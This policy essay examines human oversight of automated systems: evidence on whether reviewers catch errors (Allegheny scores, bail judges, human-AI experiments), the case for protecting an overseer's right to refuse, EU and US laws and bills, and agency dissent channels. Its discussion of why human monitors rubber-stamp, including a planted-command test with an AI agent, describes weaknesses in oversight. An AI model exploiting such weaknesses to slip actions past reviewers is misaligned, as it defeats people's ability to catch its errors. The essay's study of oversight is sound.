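An employer who sees only how often a reviewer agrees with the system cannot tell whether the reviewer notices errors or is willing to report them. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 proposals are wrong. A careful reviewer refuses 16 of those and 4 good ones. A careless reviewer refuses every fiftieth proposal without reading any. Both agree with the system 98% of the time, but the careful reviewer catches 80% of the errors and the careless one about 2%. A third reviewer spots the same 16 errors but is afraid to report them, and so agrees 100% of the time, as would someone who approved every proposal without reading it.

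Reviewers whose trust is justified agree with proposals known to be wrong much less often than with other proposals, while reviewers who rubber-stamp agree with both about equally often.

Time per case is easier to measure, but it can only rule out a real examination, not confirm one. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, Cigna's figure, but a reviewer who takes five minutes may still have spent them reading the system's summary or talking on the phone.

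If reviewers can safely refuse, their agreement is at least weak evidence that they saw nothing wrong, but their agreement is little evidence of what they saw if refusing could get them fired.

### When the scores were wrong

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child-welfare hotline workers a tool that scores each family from 1 to 20 for the risk of future harm to the children. The workers decide which reports to investigate. The county later discovered that database queries had wrongly returned zeros for some facts about families, so some of the scores were wrong. This accidental fault gave researchers a set of known errors in a real workplace. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers had seen and done up to the end of 2017.

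The highest-risk cases carried a "mandatory" label, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to override it and not investigate. Labels applied by mistake still had some influence on workers, but they overrode 43% of them, compared with 34% of all labels, even though each override meant extra work.

Workers did better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Social workers then visited the investigated families and opened a case for more than half of those with a higher true score and 15% of the rest. Those decisions did not depend on the tool's score, so they show that the workers were finding families who needed help rather than just guessing the correct score.

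The staff also took the tool into account. Before the county introduced it, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have received the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71%. They followed the score more often than not but still noticed many of its faults, which is roughly what a county would want.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons. Workers could listen to the caller and look up the family's records, so they had the correct facts even when the tool did not. They had also learned the job before the tool arrived. The tool showed only a number. An explanation might have revealed the fault, or it might have persuaded workers not to look at the records. Newer staff who have always worked with a score could be less able to spot a bad one.

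The result has limits. A score counted as "wrong" if it differed from the one the tool would have given with correct data, and that score could itself be mistaken about a child. Most of the errors were small. When the score was too high, the top risk band was the only one where workers were clearly less likely to investigate. The researchers studied past records, so they could not test which feature of the workplace made the difference.

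### When free refusal makes decisions worse

Bail judges have even more freedom to disagree. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who handled 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm predicted whether each defendant would miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime, and recommended release or detention. The judges could override it for any reason. They overrode 18% of its recommendations overall, including about 12% of those for release and over half of those for detention.

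Evaluating the overrides is difficult for two reasons. First, a strict judge can see less misconduct simply by detaining more people, without predicting it well, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Second, nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so lenient judges released many people similar to those whom stricter judges detained. The researchers used the behaviour of those released defendants to estimate what the detained ones would have done.

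The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with following the algorithm's ranking at the same release rate. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides no better than random choices. The remaining 10% outperformed it. Good and bad judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar-looking defendants, so how often a reviewer disagrees with a system is a poor guide to the quality of those disagreements.

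The better judges seem to have used information the algorithm lacked more effectively. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

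These estimates depend on the random assignment and on a method for extending the results to people whom even lenient judges detained. Simple bounds that ignore the random assignment are consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm. The researchers found similar results using several methods and definitions of misconduct. The study also relies on the city's judges having one legal objective at this stage, which is to release most defendants while keeping misconduct low. In a job with several legitimate aims, an override that looks like a mistake on one measure may serve a different aim.

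In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested how people respond when an AI system discriminates (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). They had 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some decided alone. Others saw recommendations from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told those participants which system they had and showed them which characteristics it favoured.

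Participants followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one, in about 55% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. This was enough for the discrimination to carry over into their decisions. Professionals who decided alone slightly favoured women, while those using the generic system favoured men. The fair system removed the gender gap but not the nationality bias, and participants' own preferences still influenced their choices.

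These overseers were independent by the usual standard. They could disagree with the system without risking their jobs and did so nearly half the time, but they did not direct their disagreement at its known fault. They had a financial reason to follow the system, since the researchers paid them according to how well one of their chosen applicants performed, and most would have earned more by following either system than they did from their own choices. In interviews with 13 participants, the professionals said they represented their employer's perspective and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override. A right to refuse does little to protect applicants from discrimination if overseers do not see preventing it as part of their job.

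### Do people and AI systems do better together?

The broadest answer comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared people working with an AI system against people alone and the system alone. The person made the final decision in over 95% of the arrangements. The review measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two average scores by the typical spread of scores so that results can be compared across tasks.

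People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). The outcome depended mainly on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (*g* = 0.46), but adding a person reduced performance when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

One earlier study in the review used the same layout for different tasks. Its AI system was equally accurate in the two tasks described below.

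| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People's changes to the AI system's answers added a net four errors per 100 hotel reviews but removed a net 17 errors per 100 birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI system.

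When every mistake counts equally, a more accurate system is harder to improve on, because a person needs stronger evidence to override it. AI systems have improved greatly since these experiments, so on many tasks people now have to override them more selectively to improve the results.

These results do not apply directly to a veto on dangerous actions. The experiments mostly measured accuracy, and few had stakes as uneven as those of approving a command that might delete a company's database.

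An experiment with recruiters shows that overruling a good AI system can make decisions worse when all mistakes count equally. Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, reports that recruiters' interventions cut the accuracy of the system's recommendations from 85% to 74%. He argues for removing people from simple prediction tasks of this kind. He also notes that the researchers' registered plan emphasised a different measure of decision quality, so the figure deserves some caution.

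Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) question whether such experiments give people a fair chance. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, they re-examined the 74 papers behind the review. A typical experiment had one session of about 30 decisions, with no practice, and never told participants which answers were right. Only ten papers included any condition with such feedback.

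In an August 2026 version of the analysis, experiments without feedback showed a loss compared with whichever did better alone, the person or the machine (*g* = −0.17), and those with feedback showed a small gain (*g* = 0.12). Neither figure is clearly different from zero. The contrast was sharper when the system also explained its answers, with a loss of 0.31 without feedback and a gain of 0.30 with it. None of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so some other difference between them could explain the contrast. Still, explanations could plausibly help mainly people who can find out whether the explanations are any good.

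This could also help explain the judges' poor record. They had years of experience, but a judge who detains someone never learns whether that person would have come back to court. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed also complained that they got no feedback on their own decisions or on the system's.

The evidence is better for combining judgements that people and AI systems make separately. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than people or models alone, because the two made different mistakes. That advantage depends on people making their own judgements, which an employee who approves the system's answer may not do.

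### How much depends on the power to refuse?

Allegheny County and Cigna differed in almost everything besides whether staff could refuse, so these cases don't show that the power to refuse explains why the county's workers caught errors and Cigna's doctors missed them. The county's workers heard the caller and could open the family's records, while the doctors signed denials without seeing a patient's file. The county wanted to find children at risk, but Cigna saved money with each denial. Giving Cigna's doctors a secure veto without more time or information would probably have changed few decisions.

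The examples, good and bad, are also not a fair sample of workplaces, because of how the evidence became public. Journalists and plaintiffs exposed the insurers' practices through leaked documents and former employees, who are more likely to come forward when something has gone wrong. Allegheny County opened its records to researchers, which a badly run agency would be less likely to do.

Bail decisions offer a cleaner comparison, because researchers can observe judges whose formal powers stay the same while the consequences of disagreeing with the algorithm change. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal shortly afterwards. The most likely explanation is that releasing someone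 against the algorithm's advice had become riskier for their careers, since the judges had the same powers as before and had not suddenly learned to trust it. The extra agreement made little difference to misconduct by defendants.

A recommendation can also make a decision safer for the person making it. Albright studied a change that gave judges algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that judges changed their decisions even where the algorithm's risk predictions stayed the same, so better information cannot account for the effect. In Albright's interpretation, a judge who follows a recommendation faces less blame if the defendant reoffends.

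These two studies show that career risk and blame can change how often people agree with a system, even when their formal power to refuse stays the same. They do not show how often fear makes people approve something they know is wrong. Measuring that would require changing the penalty for disagreement in one workplace and tracking what happens to known errors. NaviHealth did the first part when it tightened its target from 3% to 1%. Its records of stays, appeals and readmissions from before and after the change could show whether case managers began sending home patients they would previously have kept.

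## Should the overseer have a right to refuse?

NaviHealth's case managers could depart from a prediction, but they risked their jobs if they did. A right to refuse would remove that risk by protecting refusals made in good faith. The arguments for it include old ones about consent and blame, and a newer one about the information a refusal provides. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to write parts of such a right into law, and they disagree over the same points where these arguments are weak.

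### Agreement when refusal is not open

Companies often cite a person's approval as evidence that somebody endorsed what the system did. The argument from consent challenges that claim:

1. An approval counts as an endorsement only if the person could have withheld it without serious harm to themselves.
2. In approval-only oversight, the person could not.
3. So the approval does not count as an endorsement.

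The first premise comes from philosophers' debates about why anyone should obey a government. In 1748, David Hume rejected the theory that people tacitly consent to a government's rule by staying in the country. He compared them to a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea, and who does not consent to the captain's authority by staying aboard. A. John Simmons later described the conditions under which silence does amount to consent. When a chairman announces a new meeting time and asks for objections, silence counts because everyone knows what he is asking, has time to answer, can object easily and will not suffer badly for it. A Patriot crew with fifteen seconds to reject a launch does not have enough time to meet these conditions, and a case manager who could be fired faces consequences that are too severe.

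The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies a similar test to consent to the use of personal data. Consent is not freely given if the person is "unable to refuse or withdraw consent without detriment". Regulators doubt that employees can usually give valid consent to their employer, because employees have reason to fear saying no.

The comparison with consent is imperfect, because overseers rarely agree to something that will happen to them. A clerk who approves the refusal of a benefit gives up none of her own rights, and the claimant has not agreed to anything. The comparison still supports the narrower point that a forced "yes" is no evidence of the clerk's judgement. This does not establish that she must have a right to refuse. Her employer could solve the problem by giving her that right, or by removing the approval step and admitting that the system decides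 alone. Removing the step would at least direct complaints to the employer instead of to her.

Valid consent also requires knowing what you are agreeing to. In the invoice example from Hossain and colleagues' experiment, reviewers were free to refuse, but the basic prompt gave no sign that they were approving raw invoices. Freedom to refuse therefore makes endorsement possible but does not guarantee it.

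### Blame without control

The argument from responsibility starts with what happens after something goes wrong:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they could have prevented it.
2. An overseer whose refusal would change nothing could not have prevented it.
3. So an organisation that wants to hold the overseer responsible for harm must first provide a refusal that works.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the result of ignoring this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected,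 and the crew mishandled the stall that followed. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on the automation, which had left the crew with little practice at flying by hand and then gave them control in an emergency.

The first premise is controversial. In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined a man who decides to do something for his own reasons, unaware that someone is standing by to force him if he wavers. He could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. Approval steps can produce the same situation. Suppose a reviewer knows that a proposed deletion of medical records is illegal but approves it to please her manager, unaware that it would go ahead even if she refused. She could not have saved the records, but she deserves blame for approving. The premise withstands this objection if it covers only outcomes. A powerless overseer is then responsible for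 knowingly approving something wrong, but not for damage she could not have prevented. The forms that organisations ask people to sign seldom make this distinction.

Fear makes an overseer's responsibility harder to judge, because a frightened overseer can still refuse. Most people would excuse someone who approved a minor error to keep a job, but not someone who approved a lethal one to keep a bonus. So an overseer is less responsible when the penalty for refusing is greater, but responsibility also depends on how serious the harm is.

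A working veto does not always protect the overseer from taking the blame when a system fails. In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed the road with her bicycle. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, could have braked at any moment but was looking down at a phone, according to the National Transportation Safety Board. The board also faulted Uber for doing too little to counter the complacency that sets in when people supervise automation. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Her power to stop the car made her easy to blame, even though the job tends to erode attention. A law that gives overseers a veto without changing how courts assign blame could leave them worse off.

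### Refusals that fear suppresses

Punishing refusals also makes approvals less informative. The careful reviewer from the previous section spots 16 of the 20 wrong proposals in a batch of 1,000 and mistakenly objects to four good ones. If she acts on every objection, about one approved proposal in 245 is wrong. If fear lets her act on only a quarter of them, about one in 62 is wrong. With no reviewer, it would be one in 50. Her manager sees fewer refusals and may conclude that the system has improved.

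Some cost might be useful, since people who must give a reason are less likely to refuse on a whim. But even a modest penalty can distort decisions badly when the stakes are uneven. In the earlier example, a good action gains 1 and a harmful one loses 200. An overseer who cares only about those results should refuse any action with more than a 1-in-201 chance of being harmful. If each refusal also costs her *F*, she refuses only when the chance of harm is above

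(1 + *F*) / 201.

A penalty of 20, a tenth of the loss at stake, raises that threshold from about 0.5% to about 10%. She will then approve an action she thinks has a 5% chance of disaster, even though such approvals lose about 9 on average.

Promising to punish only the refusals that turn out to be mistaken barely helps, because the threshold is then (1 + *F*) / (201 + *F*), or 9.5% for the same penalty. When the possible losses are this unequal, most justified refusals block something harmless. At a 5% risk, 19 out of 20 do. An employer who judges refusals by their results will therefore mostly punish people for good decisions. Protection has to depend on what the overseer reasonably believed at the time, which is why the right covers refusals made in good faith and not only correct ones.

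### When a refusal does harm

That calculation assumes that doing nothing is safe. With a coding agent it often is, because the agent can delete the old database tomorrow if today's refusal was a mistake. But if hospital software warns that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a nurse wrongly dismisses the warning, the patient loses hours of treatment. The bail judges' overrides also increased misconduct, and its victims had no say in those decisions.

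The risk that a refusal will harm other people is a reason to let someone overrule the overseer, but it is a weaker reason to leave the overseer unprotected from punishment. A senior doctor can reverse a nurse's decision within minutes without disciplining her, and a nurse who isn't disciplined is more likely to speak up next time.

Protecting reviewers from punishment for refusing can also protect those with poor judgement. An employer can learn little about a reviewer's judgement from one refusal but a good deal from a long record, especially if it includes cases where the employer knows the right answer. A sensible rule would protect each refusal made in good faith but let the employer retrain or reassign someone whose refusals are repeatedly mistaken. Such a rule is hard to write because a hostile manager can describe almost any punishment as a response to a pattern of mistakes.

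None of this helps overseers who see nothing wrong. In Anthropic's planted-command experiment, testers risked nothing by refusing, and most still approved.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, and others require that officials can override the algorithm or contribute meaningfully to the decision. The research he reviews suggests that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them. Green argues that the policies therefore do harm by making faulty algorithms look acceptable. An agency can justify adopting a doubtful tool by saying that a person will supervise it, then blame that person when the tool fails. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that their proposed oversight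 works, and submit both to public review.

Green's evidence is about whether people catch errors, so it does not show that someone who has caught one gains nothing from a veto they can use safely. His remedy would do little for a case manager who knows that a patient needs another week but works under a target set last year. But he is correct that a right to refuse should not be used to justify using the system, because a hospital does not make an unreliable tool safe by telling nurses they may overrule it.

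### What European law gives overseers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its main oversight duties to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that overseers can decide not to use it, can disregard, override or reverse its output, and can halt it with a stop button or similar procedure. The design must also help overseers understand the system's limits and stay aware of automation bias. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so providers have some room to argue about how much they must do.

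Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face from street-camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people with the necessary authority have separately verified it. If each of them would let through 40% of false matches and their mistakes were unrelated, the pair would let through 16%. The second person adds little if the same resemblance fools both. People can lose their liberty over a false match in policing, migration, border control or asylum, but the rule does not apply in those fields if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

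Under the EU AI Act, the provider must build in a way to override or stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither rule forbids the employer to punish an overseer who overrides or stops the system. The Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it, but a recruiter who overrides a hiring score has not reported a breach. If her employer then demotes her, she depends mostly on national employment law.

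Under the Act as adopted, these duties were to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The GDPR affects overseers indirectly. Article 22 restricts decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects and are based solely on automated processing. According to guidance from European data-protection regulators, human involvement takes a decision out of that category only if it is more than a token gesture and the person has the authority and competence to change the result. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court applied this reasoning to Uber's removal of drivers from its app for alleged fraud and found the human involvement little more than symbolic. A company that keeps its reviewers powerless therefore risks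 breaching Article 22, but the article gives the reviewers themselves no protection.

The clearest right to refuse in European law belongs to a small group, the people whom digital work platforms put in charge of overseeing their automated systems. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers companies that use such systems to organise work through apps and websites, such as food delivery and ride-hailing. Article 10(2) requires that these overseers have the competence, training and authority to do the job, "including for overriding automated decisions". They also "enjoy protection from dismissal or its equivalent, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment" when they exercise their functions, whether or not an override turns out to be right.

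If a delivery company's software recommends suspending a courier for late deliveries, a manager whose job is to oversee such decisions can override it, and the company may not discipline her for doing so. Article 10(5) of the directive also requires a human to take any decision to suspend or terminate a worker's account, but it does not specify what that person must know or how long they must spend. Article 10(2) protects people with "the function of oversight and evaluation", and a company could argue that a manager who merely signs suspensions has a different function. The courts may have to decide whether the protection covers the person whose signature the directive requires.

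A directive sets out what national laws must achieve, and a worker generally cannot enforce it directly against a private company. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put this one into national law. An overseer in a country that missed the deadline has to wait for the national rules before she can use them against her employer.

### A federal bill for American clinicians

The United States has no general law like the AI Act, and its main proposals for a right to refuse concern health care. The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025), a bill that Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced on 9 October, would cover doctors, nurses and other health professionals who use "clinical decision support", software that produces predictions or recommendations about care. Employers would have to let them override an output when, in their judgement at the time, doing so is appropriate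 for the patient. An override therefore could not be judged by what happened to the patient later.

The bill would forbid many forms of retaliation, including dismissal, demotion, a more burdensome work schedule, a poor performance review, and the loss of training or permission to work from home. Employers who retaliated could face a penalty of up to $76,987 per violation, or ten times that for repeat violations. They would also have to train staff in how the software can go wrong and set up a committee to advise on its use, with at least as many ordinary staff as managers.

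The bill might have protected some of the people described in the previous section, such as NaviHealth's case managers or Cigna's doctors, because its definition of a health professional includes anyone whom a health plan employs to decide whether to cover treatment. It would also require employers to prohibit the sharing of "override data" on identifiable professionals, which means any data on how closely they follow the software. A manager would find it hard to enforce NaviHealth's target of staying within 1% of a prediction without circulating such data. The bill would have done less for a Cigna doctor who slowed down to read each file, since it protects people who disagree with the software but not those who take longer to decide.

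Reviewers improve when they learn whether they were right, but an employer that is not allowed to share individual override records will struggle to tell them, or to identify staff whose overrides are consistently good or bad. The bill makes exceptions for lawsuits and for informing patients, and it lets employers study the software's performance, but it has no clear exception for private feedback to the professional concerned. Allowing that feedback while keeping it out of pay and promotion decisions might preserve most of the protection.

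### California's vetoed bill

California came closer to enacting a right to refuse. Assembly Bill 2575, by Liz Ortega, passed both houses of the legislature on 31 August 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September. The final text, as posted on the legislation-tracking site GovBuddy (*AB 2575*, 2026), would have barred employers from retaliating against a worker providing direct patient care "solely" because the worker overrode or relied on clinical decision software.

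The bill protected nurses who followed the software as well as those who overrode it, in response to a complaint Ortega had heard from nurses. She told Capitol Weekly (*AB 2575*) that employers expected nurses to follow the software, but blamed them if they followed it into an error and might punish them if they overrode it. If the bill had protected only overrides, a nurse worried about her job would have had a reason to disagree with the software even when it was right. Protecting both choices would have let her decide on the merits. However, the word "solely" weakened the protection, because an employer with any second reason for punishing a nurse could have argued that the override was not the only one.

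The nurses' union that sponsored the bill based its case on what nurses can see at the bedside. In National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, Sandy Reding, president of the California Nurses Association, calls nurses "the last line of defense" and says they catch errors every day that would otherwise reach patients. A representative of the association also told Capitol Weekly that nurses have a professional duty to speak up for patients, and that they often cannot double-check an AI tool because they do not know what information went into it. This is a sound argument for protecting nurses who spot errors, but if they often cannot check the tool, protection alone would leave many errors unnoticed. The union movement also had an interest in protecting jobs, and the president of the state labour federation praised the bill for ensuring that AI tools "do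 not replace our jobs".

In the California Hospital Association's *Urge Senators to Oppose Assembly Bill 2575* (2026), hospitals replied that they shared the bill's goals and that clinicians already had full authority over care decisions. They objected to losing the ability to respond when clinicians use that authority badly. In the association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a coalition of hospitals, physicians and insurers warned that workers could override software without review or supervision, and that a hospital would expose itself to liability if it used peer review or discipline to address a clinician's mistake.

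The danger they describe is real, since a nurse who wrongly dismisses a sepsis warning does harm a patient. But the final bill allowed more discipline than their summary suggests. The California Hospital Association's web note *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)* describes a ban on adverse action against the worker "even when a patient is harmed". Under the text the legislature passed, workers still had to meet the normal standard of care and follow their employer's written procedures. A hospital could have disciplined a nurse for careless treatment even if it involved an override, but it could not have relied on a procedure that simply required her to accept the software's output. Hospitals would have risked having to prove their motive, and some might have let a poor decision pass to avoid a dispute.

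According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), Newsom vetoed the bill on the related ground that it would have the Labor Commissioner, who enforces the state's employment laws, decide questions about clinical standards that are beyond that office's expertise. The legislators had tried to prevent this by providing that the commissioner need not decide whether a worker met the standard of care, and that a finding of retaliation would not settle any malpractice case or action against the worker's licence.

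The clause answers much of the objection, but not all of it. Suppose a hospital dismisses a nurse after an override and gives poor care as the reason. To decide whether that was the true reason, the commissioner could look at how the hospital treated other nurses who made similar mistakes that did not involve the software. If there are no such cases, it is hard to tell without asking whether the care was poor. A revised bill could send that question to the board that licenses nurses and leave the commissioner to decide the hospital's motive.

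American labour law already handles a similar problem. A federal safety rule protects employees who refuse a task because they reasonably fear death or serious injury and have no better option. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), after two maintenance workers refused to step onto a wire-mesh screen from which a colleague had recently fallen to his death. Officials who apply the rule have to judge whether a fear was reasonable, often in technical settings, without being engineers. Clinical judgements may be harder for outsiders to assess, but the difference is one of degree. The rule also covers only danger to the workers themselves, whereas nurses want to act on danger to patients.

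### Who answers for a missed error

AB 2575 also directly addressed the moral crumple zone. In negligence law, a "superseding cause" is a later event that breaks the causal link between a defendant's wrong and the harm, so the defendant is not liable. A company that sold or used faulty clinical software might argue that a nurse's failure to override it was such an event. GovBuddy's text of the bill would have barred that defence in most cases. Companies could still have presented evidence that they had taken reasonable precautions or that others shared the fault.

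A right to refuse cannot help nurses who never notice the error, but this part of the bill gives them some help. It also fits Green's criticism, because a company that cannot escape liability by blaming the overseer has more reason to make the software safe. Nonalgorithmic points out that the veto message does not discuss the clause, so it is unclear whether Newsom objected to it or just rejected it with the rest of the bill.

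An earlier version of the bill would have helped nurses notice more errors. A California State Assembly committee's analysis describes a duty to give health workers specified information about AI tools, which Capitol Weekly lists as the tool's intended role, its known risks and limits, and how it generates its outputs. The hospital coalition argued that the duty would create paperwork without useful information, especially for older software that does not fit the categories. The legislature dropped the duty before passing the bill, so the version sent to the governor addressed whether nurses may refuse without requiring the information that would help them decide when to do so.

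Newsom did sign Assembly Bill 1979 on the same day. As Nonalgorithmic explains, it requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve a clinician's independent judgement when software informs care, and it bars AI from independently performing work that the law reserves for licensed professionals. Nor was he hostile to labour's AI agenda in general. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that unions got seven of the nine AI bills they had pushed for. But AB 1979 does not protect clinicians who use their judgement to disagree with the software. In a statement carried by Targeted News Service, the nurses' union said the veto gave hospitals "a green light to discipline nurses" who override unsafe AI. That overstates the position, since other employment and whistleblower laws still apply, but a nurse would have to argue her case under rules that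 were not written with software in mind.

### Powers and protections compared

| Law or bill | Power to refuse or override | Protection for using it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes, for high-risk systems | None specific to overrides | Adopted 2024; Commission proposed delaying these duties |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Indirect: a reviewer without authority does not count as human involvement | None | In force |
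| Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | Yes, for the platform's overseers | Yes | In force; national laws due by 2 December 2026 |
| Right to Override Act (US) | Yes, for health professionals | Yes | Introduced October 2025 |
| AB 2575 (California) | Partial: employers could not rely on rules that require deference | Yes, against retaliation based solely on an override or reliance | Vetoed September 2026 |
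| AB 1979 (California) | Partial: facilities must take reasonable steps to preserve judgement | None specific to overrides | Signed September 2026 |

Of the measures that became law, only the Platform Work Directive both gives overseers the power to overrule a machine and protects them when they use it. The AI Act covers far more kinds of work but grants only the power. A recruiter using a hiring tool and a manager at a delivery app may therefore both be entitled to overrule a machine, but only the manager is explicitly protected from punishment for doing so. The most likely reason for the difference is that the AI Act grew out of product-safety law, which regulates what manufacturers sell, whereas the directive is employment law.

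Even full protection does little for overseers who, like Cigna's doctors, have no time to read the files. The Platform Work Directive comes closest to solving this problem because it requires platforms to provide "sufficient human resources" for effective oversight. The AI Act requires "support" for overseers, which could have the same effect if regulators interpret it to include time. Neither law limits the number of cases per hour, so an overseer who believes the workload makes checking impossible would have to persuade a regulator or a court.

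## What do dissent channels and independent reviewers add?

An overseer who disagrees with a system, or objects to a workload that makes checking it impossible, is unlikely to sue their employer. A dissent channel gives them an easier way to get an answer, but it helps only when someone already has an objection. An independent reviewer with separate evidence may find errors that the overseer missed.

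### Three established channels

The best-documented dissent channels belong to US government agencies, whose staff use them to challenge policies and safety decisions, not the output of AI systems. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach (2020) compared six agencies in *Stifling Dissent*, a report for the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. Some channels only ensure that leaders hear an objection, while others require an investigation and a conclusion.

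The State Department's Dissent Channel, which dates from the Vietnam War, is the simpler kind. The rules in *Dissent Channel* (1998) let any US citizen on the department's regular staff send a message about foreign policy to the Secretary of State's planning staff without a supervisor's clearance. The planning staff must immediately copy it to the Secretary and other senior officials, acknowledge it within two working days and normally give a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days, but the rules don't require the department to put the policy on hold until then. Managers may not penalise the sender or mention the message negatively in a performance review, and the department's inspector general investigates complaints.

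The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, created its Differing Professional Opinion process in 1980, a year after the Three Mile Island accident. As Van Schooten and Schwellenbach describe it, any employee or contractor can challenge a settled position, through a surrogate if they want to stay anonymous. A panel of at least three people works with the dissenter to define the dispute, then reads internal documents, interviews staff and writes a report. Where feasible, the panelists come from outside the dissenter's chain of command, and one should come from a list the dissenter supplies. A senior manager then decides, and an employee can appeal the decision to the agency's top career official.

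The NRC has a separate "non-concurrence" process for positions still in draft, according to a poster by the agency. An objection at that stage can change a decision before it takes effect, whereas a settled position usually stays in force while an objection is reviewed. In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's lead inspector at California's Diablo Canyon plant, argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that the equipment could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The agency took about a year to reject his dissent and his appeal, and the reactors kept running during that time.

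NASA set up its formal dissent process after the space shuttle Columbia disaster. In January 2003, a piece of foam hit the shuttle's wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage, but managers did not pursue the requests, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts. The accident investigators observed that the engineers had had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to show that it was safe. Under the dissent process, the two sides write a joint document setting out the facts they agree on and their separate arguments, and the dissenter can appeal up to the head of the agency. According to Van Schooten and Schwellenbach, NASA usually puts the disputed decision on hold, but a manager can go ahead by accepting responsibility for the risk.

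The investigators also wanted an independent technical authority, with its own funding and no responsibility for cost or schedule, to control technical standards and any exceptions to them. NASA now gives that role to engineers, safety officials and medical officers whose funding and reporting lines are separate from the projects they check. In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recorded a "no-go" for the next shuttle launch because foam might come loose again, but the agency's head, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle suffered damage, and the flight returned safely. Their objection did not bind Griffin, but he had to overrule it openly, knowing the risk.

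### Few users and slow answers

People seldom use these channels. Most of the figures below come from Van Schooten and Schwellenbach, and the State Department's count comes from Berndt and Holzer's *The State Department Dissent Channel*.

| Channel | Recorded use | Time to an answer |
|---|---|---|
| State Department, Dissent Channel | almost 9 messages a year, 1972–2017 | normally 30–60 working days |
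| NRC, differing professional opinions | just over 3 a year, 2010–2018 | mostly 200–300 days, 2005–2013 |
| NRC, non-concurrence | almost 15 a year, 2010–2018 | no hard deadline |
| NASA, formal dissent | no central count | between 4 and 7 months in two cases |
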